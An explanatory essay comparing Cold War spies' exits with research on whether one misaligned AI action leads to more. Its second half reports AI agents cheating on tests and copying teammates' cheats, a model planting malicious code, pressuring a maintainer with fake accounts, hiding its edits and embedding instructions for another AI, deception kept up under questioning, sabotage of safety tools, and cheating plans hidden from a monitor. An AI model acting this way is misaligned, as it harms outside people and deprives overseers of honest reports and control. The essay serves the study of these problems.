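Robert Lipka was a young Army clerk at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. He left in 1967, when his military service ended. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, took notes on the KGB's files about Lipka and later brought them to Britain. According to these notes, Lipka tried to discourage the KGB from contacting him again by claiming that he had been a double agent for the Americans all along. The KGB didn't believe him, because the documents he had supplied were too valuable. It kept trying to renew contact for at least 11 years.

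American officials put the end of his spying later, in the early 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Communism Fades, U.S. Goes Hunting for Moles*. Whichever date is right, he stayed out for more than 20 years. The KGB could have exposed him with a letter but apparently never did. It doesn't seem to have punished Prime for turning down a government job, either. Both cases fit the earlier argument that a service has little to gain from exposing a spy who quits.

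The FBI found Lipka after the Cold War, when defectors and opened archives led it to spies who had been inactive for decades. In 1993 it sent a man posing as a Russian to meet him, as it later did with Pitts. Lipka met the man and took money from him, but he had left the NSA 26 years earlier and had no current secrets to sell. His long break from spying was therefore partly due to circumstances. The FBI arrested him in February 1996.

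Theodore Hall was never arrested. In 1944, as a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, New Mexico, he told the Soviets how American scientists planned to set off an atomic bomb by implosion, using explosives to crush its core inward. He took no payment, and later said he had feared what might happen if only the United States had the bomb.

The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but did not have the evidence to charge him. He moved to Cambridge, England, and became a pioneer in using X-rays to analyze biological samples. The NSA revealed his spying in 1995, when it released a decoded Soviet cable that named him. He died in 1999.

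It is unclear when Hall stopped spying. He lost his access when he left Los Alamos in 1946, but according to some accounts, he was in touch with Soviet officers again later in the 1940s. By his own reasoning, he had little cause to continue after 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb and ended the American monopoly. A spy with a limited purpose like his can achieve it and stop, but Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers wanted to help the Cuban revolution, which gave them no such stopping point.

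### Whittaker Chambers keeps a life preserver

Whittaker Chambers was a courier rather than an insider. In the 1930s he collected documents from American officials for Soviet military intelligence. By 1938 Stalin's purges had destroyed his faith in communism. His superiors had ordered him to Moscow, and he suspected that he would not come back.

Before breaking with the Soviets, Chambers held back a set of documents and microfilm and gave them to his wife's nephew, who hid them in a house in Brooklyn. Chambers called them his life preserver because he could use them to expose the network if the Soviets came after him. This reversed the usual leverage, since the Soviets now had to worry about what he could reveal. He then took his family into hiding in Florida.

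In 1939 Whittaker Chambers told Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, about the network but did not mention the documents. He produced them only in 1948, after he had named Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, as a communist and Hiss had sued him for libel. The government never prosecuted Chambers.

An insider could copy this method, but the papers that protect him from his handler would also be evidence against him. Police found incriminating material in Prime's house. Chambers also had less to lose by talking, since he had no government career to protect. Even so, he is the only person discussed here who broke away for good and told his own government before it caught him.

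### Jim Nicholson goes back from prison

Jim Nicholson, a former CIA officer, renewed contact with the Russians from prison, even though he no longer had access to secrets. He had pleaded guilty in 1997 and was serving a sentence of more than 23 years when he sent his son Nathan to the Russian consulate in San Francisco in 2006. Nathan later met a Russian officer in Mexico City, Lima and Cyprus, and collected his father's "pension".

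Nicholson's old secrets were out of date, but the Russians still wanted to know how the FBI had caught him. A spy who has lost access can still be tempted if he knows something the other side wants. Fear of exposure could not have driven Nicholson, since everyone already knew what he had done. He wanted money for his family, and he may also have missed feeling useful. The FBI arrested his son Nathan in January 2009, and in 2011 a judge added eight years to Nicholson's sentence.

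### What the lasting exits had in common

Four things keep a spy working: his handler, fear of exposure, money and his own excuses. The last column of the table shows which of these seems to have been missing or weakest during each break. Those entries are judgments, since few of these spies left a record of their thinking at the time.

| Spy | What prompted the break | Did the service resist? | How long it lasted | What ended it | Missing or weakest |
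|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts | A missed meeting and a new job | No sign of it | About 3 years | FBI officers posing as Russians | Handler |
| Prime | Resignation, reportedly from weariness | Yes, by persuasion | About 2½ years, then a partial return | His arrest for other crimes | Handler, until 1980 |
| Whitworth | Retirement, fear and unpaid work | Walker expected him back | About 13 months | A call from Walker's ex-wife | Money |
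| Lipka | The end of his military service | Yes, for at least 11 years | More than 20 years | The FBI's search for old spies | Handler |
| Hall | Leaving Los Alamos, perhaps also the Soviet bomb | Unclear | About 50 years | His death | Money |
| Chambers | Lost faith and fear of being killed | He expected violence | The rest of his life | His death | Excuses |
| Nicholson | Arrest | No, it paid him again | About 10 years | His own approach through his son | Fear of exposure |

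The absence of any single mechanism does not explain why some spies stopped for good and others didn't. Pitts and Lipka both lost contact with their handlers, and both later met with people posing as Russians for the FBI. By then Lipka had been out of government for decades, but Pitts could still take secret manuals from his office.

Access seems to matter more. Lipka and Hall lost access to secrets when they left their posts, and neither is known to have kept material to sell. Chambers kept documents, but to protect himself. Prime and Whitworth took material with them when they left, and both later delivered some of it. David Boone, an Army analyst who sold NSA documents to the KGB, also fits this pattern. He lost his clearance in 1990, and his regular meetings with his handler ended when he retired the next year. He then worked for computer companies in Germany for seven years before the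 FBI arrested him.

Having something to replace the spying may also help. Hall had his research, and Chambers became a successful editor at *Time* magazine. Whitworth, by contrast, had an empty trailer and a plan to sell computers.

Having another person know is less clearly helpful. Hall told his wife before they married, and she kept his secret for decades. Chambers's wife went into hiding with him. But the wives of Pitts and Prime went to the authorities, as did Walker's ex-wife. A spouse who knows can make it harder to go back to spying, as Bonnie Hanssen did for a time, but she can also turn the spy in. That risk gives a spy who wants to quit a reason to keep the secret, which leaves no one to check whether he has stopped.

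Seven cases are too few to show how often attempts to stop succeed. Three of the seven spies stayed out for at least 20 years. Even if the seven were a random sample of all spies who ever took a break, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. The sample is not random, because each case is here for a break that was unusual and well known. Hall would be missing if American codebreakers had not read Soviet cables.

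The cases also cannot show that losing access caused anyone to stop, since some of these people gave up their access because they already wanted to get out. Prime resigned from GCHQ and then refused to look for another government job, though the KGB urged him to. He might have stopped passing secrets even if he had kept his job.

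## Whether one misaligned action by an AI system leads to more

Unlike a spy, an AI system can be copied, so researchers can give one copy a history that includes a misdeed and another a history without one, then compare what the copies do next.

The systems in these studies are language models, which write text and operate computers by continuing the text in front of them. Developers call a model an agent when it works on a task with software tools and little human direction. A misaligned action goes against what a model's developers and users intend. Examples include deceiving them and cheating on a task. Researchers who write that a model "cheats" or "justifies" something are describing its output, not its feelings.

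A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it is working from. The context includes its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. Acting changes the context but not the weights. If a model cheats on Monday and someone starts a new conversation with it on Tuesday, the model is the same as it was before it cheated.

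One misdeed can therefore lead to another in only a few ways. The record of it may stay in the model's context or in notes the model reads later. Training may reward the misdeed, which does change the weights. Or another AI system may read the record and do the same thing.

### What a misdeed reveals and what it changes

Unlike a spy's arrest, which reveals little about his colleagues, a misdeed by one copy of a model is evidence about all the other copies, because they have the same weights and would presumably sometimes act the same way in the same situation. In a July 2026 security test, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the company Anthropic, took forbidden actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

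Models also differ in ways that resemble a fixed propensity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often various models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat and that more capable models did not clearly do so more often. It concluded that how developers train a model strongly affects how much it cheats.

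As with spies, repeated misaligned actions don't by themselves show that the first caused the later ones. If a task is impossible to do honestly, a model has the same incentive to cheat at every step.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by assigning the model a history. They save its context at a point where it could cheat, then write one continuation in which it cheats and another in which it acts honestly. They keep everything else the same and run each version many times on the same next task. If the model then cheats in 40% of the runs where its history includes cheating and 10% of the runs where it doesn't, the history accounts for the 30-point difference.

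Even this design can't separate the effect of having cheated from the effect of seeing how to cheat and whether it worked, because the record shows the model both. A third version can help by attributing the same cheat to someone else. If the model is just as likely to copy the cheat in that version, having cheated itself has no additional effect.

### A cheat in the record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports an experiment much like this. It was part of a larger study of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing it. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test of their code required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to satisfy the tests and told them to stop and explain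 if they could not finish honestly.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a separate experiment, the agents had a record of a successful cheat on the same problem. 72 of 84 agents (86%) cheated when the record described the cheat as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 did when it described the same cheat as a teammate's work.

The 7% comes from a different experiment, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A cheat in the record made cheating far more likely. The effect was slightly stronger when the cheat appeared under a teammate's name, so the agents were probably influenced by seeing a method and a sign that the grader would accept it, rather than by a tendency to stay consistent with their own past.

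The agents had not really written the earlier attempt, but a model starting a new session knows its past only as text it is given, even when it did write that text. The wording does seem to matter, since agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84). Tests with invented histories may therefore understate the effect of real ones.

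Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a test in which AISI had four Claude models work on AI safety research, with opportunities to undermine it quietly. None did so unprompted. AISI then gave the models tasks with an assigned history in which the sabotage had already begun, and some models continued it, though only in a small share of runs. This suggests that a model can continue sabotage it would not start itself, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

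### Replaying the July 2026 attack

The same institute has also replayed a real incident. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the test, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet and some of its safety filters were switched off.

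After failing to get into the network, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project run by an outsider. It submitted the code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

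During long tasks, when the record grows too large for an AI model to handle, the model commonly writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used such a summary to restart the task just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. By this point Mythos 5 had already posted a false bug report containing hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant, and the summary included this.

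The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. These included statements that the maintainer was a real person, that the attack was outside the task, and that it would not help with the task. A simulator without internet access stood in for the outside world. The researchers ran 225 replays with each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

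Across the ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack or prepared to. Individual models ranged from always doing so to never doing so, as with Claude Opus 5.5. Since every model started from the same summaries, this range must come from differences between the models. Those that stopped usually did not undo the earlier actions against the maintainer, like a spy who breaks off contact but tells nobody what he has given away.

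The replays had no comparison group with a clean history, so they cannot show how much the earlier actions mattered. A second experiment in the same report allows a rough comparison. The researchers gave eight models 100 invented security tasks that began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 attacked frequently in the replays, where an attack was already under way.

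This looks like state dependence, but the two experiments counted different things. The replays counted preparations as well as attempts to deliver the code. Mythos 5 had also done some of the hardest work before the replays began. After two failures, it had set up an account on the website that hosted the project. When GPT-5.5 held back in the invented tasks, it mostly cited practical barriers like this. The earlier misconduct may have made the next step easier without making the model more willing to take it, much as Robert Hanssen's first years of spying left him with contacts he could reuse.

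A fairer comparison would give the models a summary in which the same account existed for an innocent reason.

### Justifications that multiplied

Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise, but it usually gave poor reasons. When asked directly, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. In about 2%, it cited the bug report or code change it had submitted itself.

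In 25 replays with all the clarifications in place, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more bad reasons for thinking so. The evidence had not moved in that direction. In 18 of the 25 runs, a judge model found that what Mythos 5 had seen since the restart counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found that the evidence favored a link in only one run.

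This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a spy who grows more convinced by his own excuses. But time alone could have produced it, because the clarifications came at the start of an ever longer text and their influence may have faded. To show that the attack itself caused this, researchers would have to ask the same questions after an equal number of turns of permitted work.

The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect training favored whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. If so, the bias was in the weights before the attack began, and the attack only gave it more chances to appear.

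Anthropic studied four other incidents in which its models reached the open internet while believing their instructions, which said they were in a simulation. It found less of this biased reasoning in later models and tentatively credits changes in training. AISI's researchers are more cautious, because the later models also recognized more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the invented tasks.

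### Admitting or hiding a misdeed

A cover-up is the clearest case of one misdeed leading to another, because it requires an earlier misdeed to conceal. Researchers test for cover-ups by questioning a model after it has misbehaved.

Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, did some of the first work. In a 2023 experiment, it had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a stock trader who receives an illegal tip. The model often traded on the tip, hid the reason from its manager and usually repeated the lie when the manager asked. Apollo reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that once OpenAI's o1 had deceived someone, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. Many of Apollo's scenarios instructed the model to pursue a goal above everything else, so the results show that o1 could behave this way but not how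 often it would in ordinary use.

Developers now publish results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's finding that an early version sometimes "doubled down" on deception when questioned. Apollo advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic released a later one. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview described rare cases in which early versions broke a restriction and then tried to hide that they had done so. In one, the model made sure its edits would not appear in a project's change history.

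In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to let a model admit misbehavior without penalty. They trained a version of GPT-5 to add a separate report to each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. The training rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report could lower the answer's score. Charney's amnesty for spies rests on a similar idea. On tests meant to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

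That figure is a share of all answers, not of misdeeds. If the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have hidden about one misdeed in five.

Punishing misbehavior can make it harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues used a second model to read a coding model's written reasoning, and penalized the coding model during training when that reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the coding model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans to cheat.

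A model may continue a harmful action even after acknowledging the harm. When AISI's researchers asked directly, most of the models they tested said that continuing the attack on the maintainer would harm a real person, but then often continued when the task resumed. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

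### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Psychologists have also looked for milder effects of a model's own past behavior, using an essay experiment like those earlier run on students. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its ratings moved toward the position it had argued, even though, according to PsyPost, the researchers had told it not to base its answers on the essay.

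In a second study, some copies of the model received a prompt implying that they could choose which essay to write. Their ratings moved further than those of copies that had received an order. Lehr and colleagues report that the effects were larger than those usually found in people. They interpret the result as a working equivalent of human selfhood, but add that nobody knows how closely the process resembles human attitude change.

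A simpler explanation for the basic effect is that the essay was still in GPT-4o's context when it gave its ratings, and language models tend to continue in line with what they have just read. Telling the model to ignore the essay does not remove it from the context. Vaid's agents were likewise influenced by cheats they had not committed.

The effect of choice is more interesting, but GPT-4o may have picked it up from its training text, which probably contained many accounts of the older studies that reported the effect. The large replication by Vaidis and colleagues found no such effect in people, so GPT-4o behaved more like the subjects in those older studies than like the replication's participants.

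Neither study tells us much about persistence. A change that depends on an essay in the context should vanish when the conversation ends.

### When training rewards a misdeed

Training can make the effect of a misaligned action permanent, because it adjusts the model's weights toward whatever the training examples contain or the grader rewards. Researchers were surprised by how far the change could spread beyond the behavior they had trained.

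In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without disclosing them. They then asked the model about unrelated matters. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The trained model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

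As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for it for a computer security class. When the context gave this legitimate reason for the bad code, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

Training a model to cheat in minor ways can also lead to more serious misbehavior. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as stuffing a poem with words the grader counted. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave answers about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

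However, the change may be easy to undo. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

In all these studies, the model learned from bad examples that researchers had written or selected, but a spy chooses his first act himself. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, came closer to the spy's situation. The researchers took a model that had read descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training program that they knew allowed such cheating. The model tried different approaches, and training reinforced whatever scored well.

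After the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests unrelated to scoring points. It cooperated with people who described malicious aims, and it wrote reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the tool in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training fixed its behavior in chat-style conversations, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

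The researchers also tried adding a line to the training instructions that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, doing so in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that a model learns from human writing that people who cheat also tend to lie and do harm. Training it to cheat against instructions would then strengthen all of these traits, while training it to cheat with permission would strengthen cheating only as a way of following instructions. The earlier security-class examples also support this explanation.

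Permission to cheat makes cheating more common but less likely to lead to other misconduct. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a sentence that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. In Anthropic's training, the model still cheated almost all the time when it had permission, but the permission mostly kept the habit from spreading to sabotage and deception.

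Anthropic made cheating unusually easy to learn in this study by supplying the descriptions and choosing vulnerable tasks. The result shows that rewarding one kind of misdeed can produce others, but not how often this happens when companies train models for release.

### When one agent copies another

The first agent to cheat in a group can lead others to cheat without any training. In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, each agent could read a shared file of code its teammates had submitted, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

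One example was usually enough. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated when the file contained different numbers of accepted cheats.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting the cheat made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. When the file noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

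Vaid thinks agents also treat the label as permission, since the same code spread more when the system had accepted it. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. When the file included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted any cheating. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was labeled as accepted. In a group with one cheater and no accepted labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

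Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work. A single planted agent cheated in every round. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of that difference may have arisen because neighbors faced the same conditions, but the other experiments assigned the cheat at random and found large effects.

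The spread was far from universal. On the other programming problem used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

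Every experiment used programming problems with a faulty test that honest work was bound to fail. An agent that could succeed honestly might have less reason to use a teammate's cheat.

### What would make misbehavior last

Vaid ran two experiments on whether cheating carries over to a new problem. In both, the first problem came with either an accepted cheat or an empty file, and the second always came with an empty file. In one experiment the same conversation continued, and in the other a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

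| How the second problem reached the agent | Cheated, after an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated, after an empty file on the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The 38-percentage-point difference within one conversation is much larger than chance would produce with 84 conversations in each group. The seven-point difference through notes could easily be chance. Most of the effect disappeared when the AI system had notes instead of the full record of the conversation.

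Even the larger difference isn't purely the effect of having cheated, because Vaid assigned only what the agents saw. Most agents who see an accepted cheat copy it, so agents in the 70% group had a teammate's example in the record and usually a cheat of their own.

If cheating once makes an agent more likely to cheat again in the same conversation, the length of the conversation could matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 30% chance of cheating on each problem until it first cheats, and a 70% chance on each one after that. Over ten problems in one conversation, it will cheat about 5.7 times on average. The average falls to 3.6 if it starts a new conversation after every second problem, and to 3 if it starts one for every problem. If the effect is real, a user could limit persistence by starting new conversations more often, without changing the model.

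The four things that keep a spy working apply to AI systems to different degrees. A handler's praise has no obvious equivalent in these experiments. The nearest thing to it was the cheating agent recommending its method in the team's chat, and that made almost no difference. When it did so, 53 of 84 agents copied the method, compared with 54 of 84 when it stayed silent. A user could in principle threaten to report a model's earlier misdeed unless it committed another, but none of these studies tested that.

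Like spies who fear exposure, some AI models conceal what they have done, whatever causes them to do so. Hiding one action can require further concealment as long as someone keeps asking about it. But the next conversation starts with no secret to protect, unless the model has recorded it in its notes. A spy cannot start over this way, because he remembers what he did and a foreign service has the evidence in its files.

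Rewards, the counterpart of a spy's payments, matter only during training. A model in use doesn't come to depend on its next reward the way Aldrich Ames came to depend on payments to support his spending. During training, though, a reward directly changes the model and every copy later made from it, which money cannot do to a spy.

Self-justification is the best candidate for how one misaligned action leads to more within a task, and an excuse can persist after the text that produced it is gone. When Mythos 5 summarized its work during the July attack, it called the real people it had targeted "personas", so the excuse became part of the context for its next steps. AISI's researchers changed "personas" to "people" before running their replays, but Mythos 5 still continued the attack, so the inherited wording cannot be the whole explanation.
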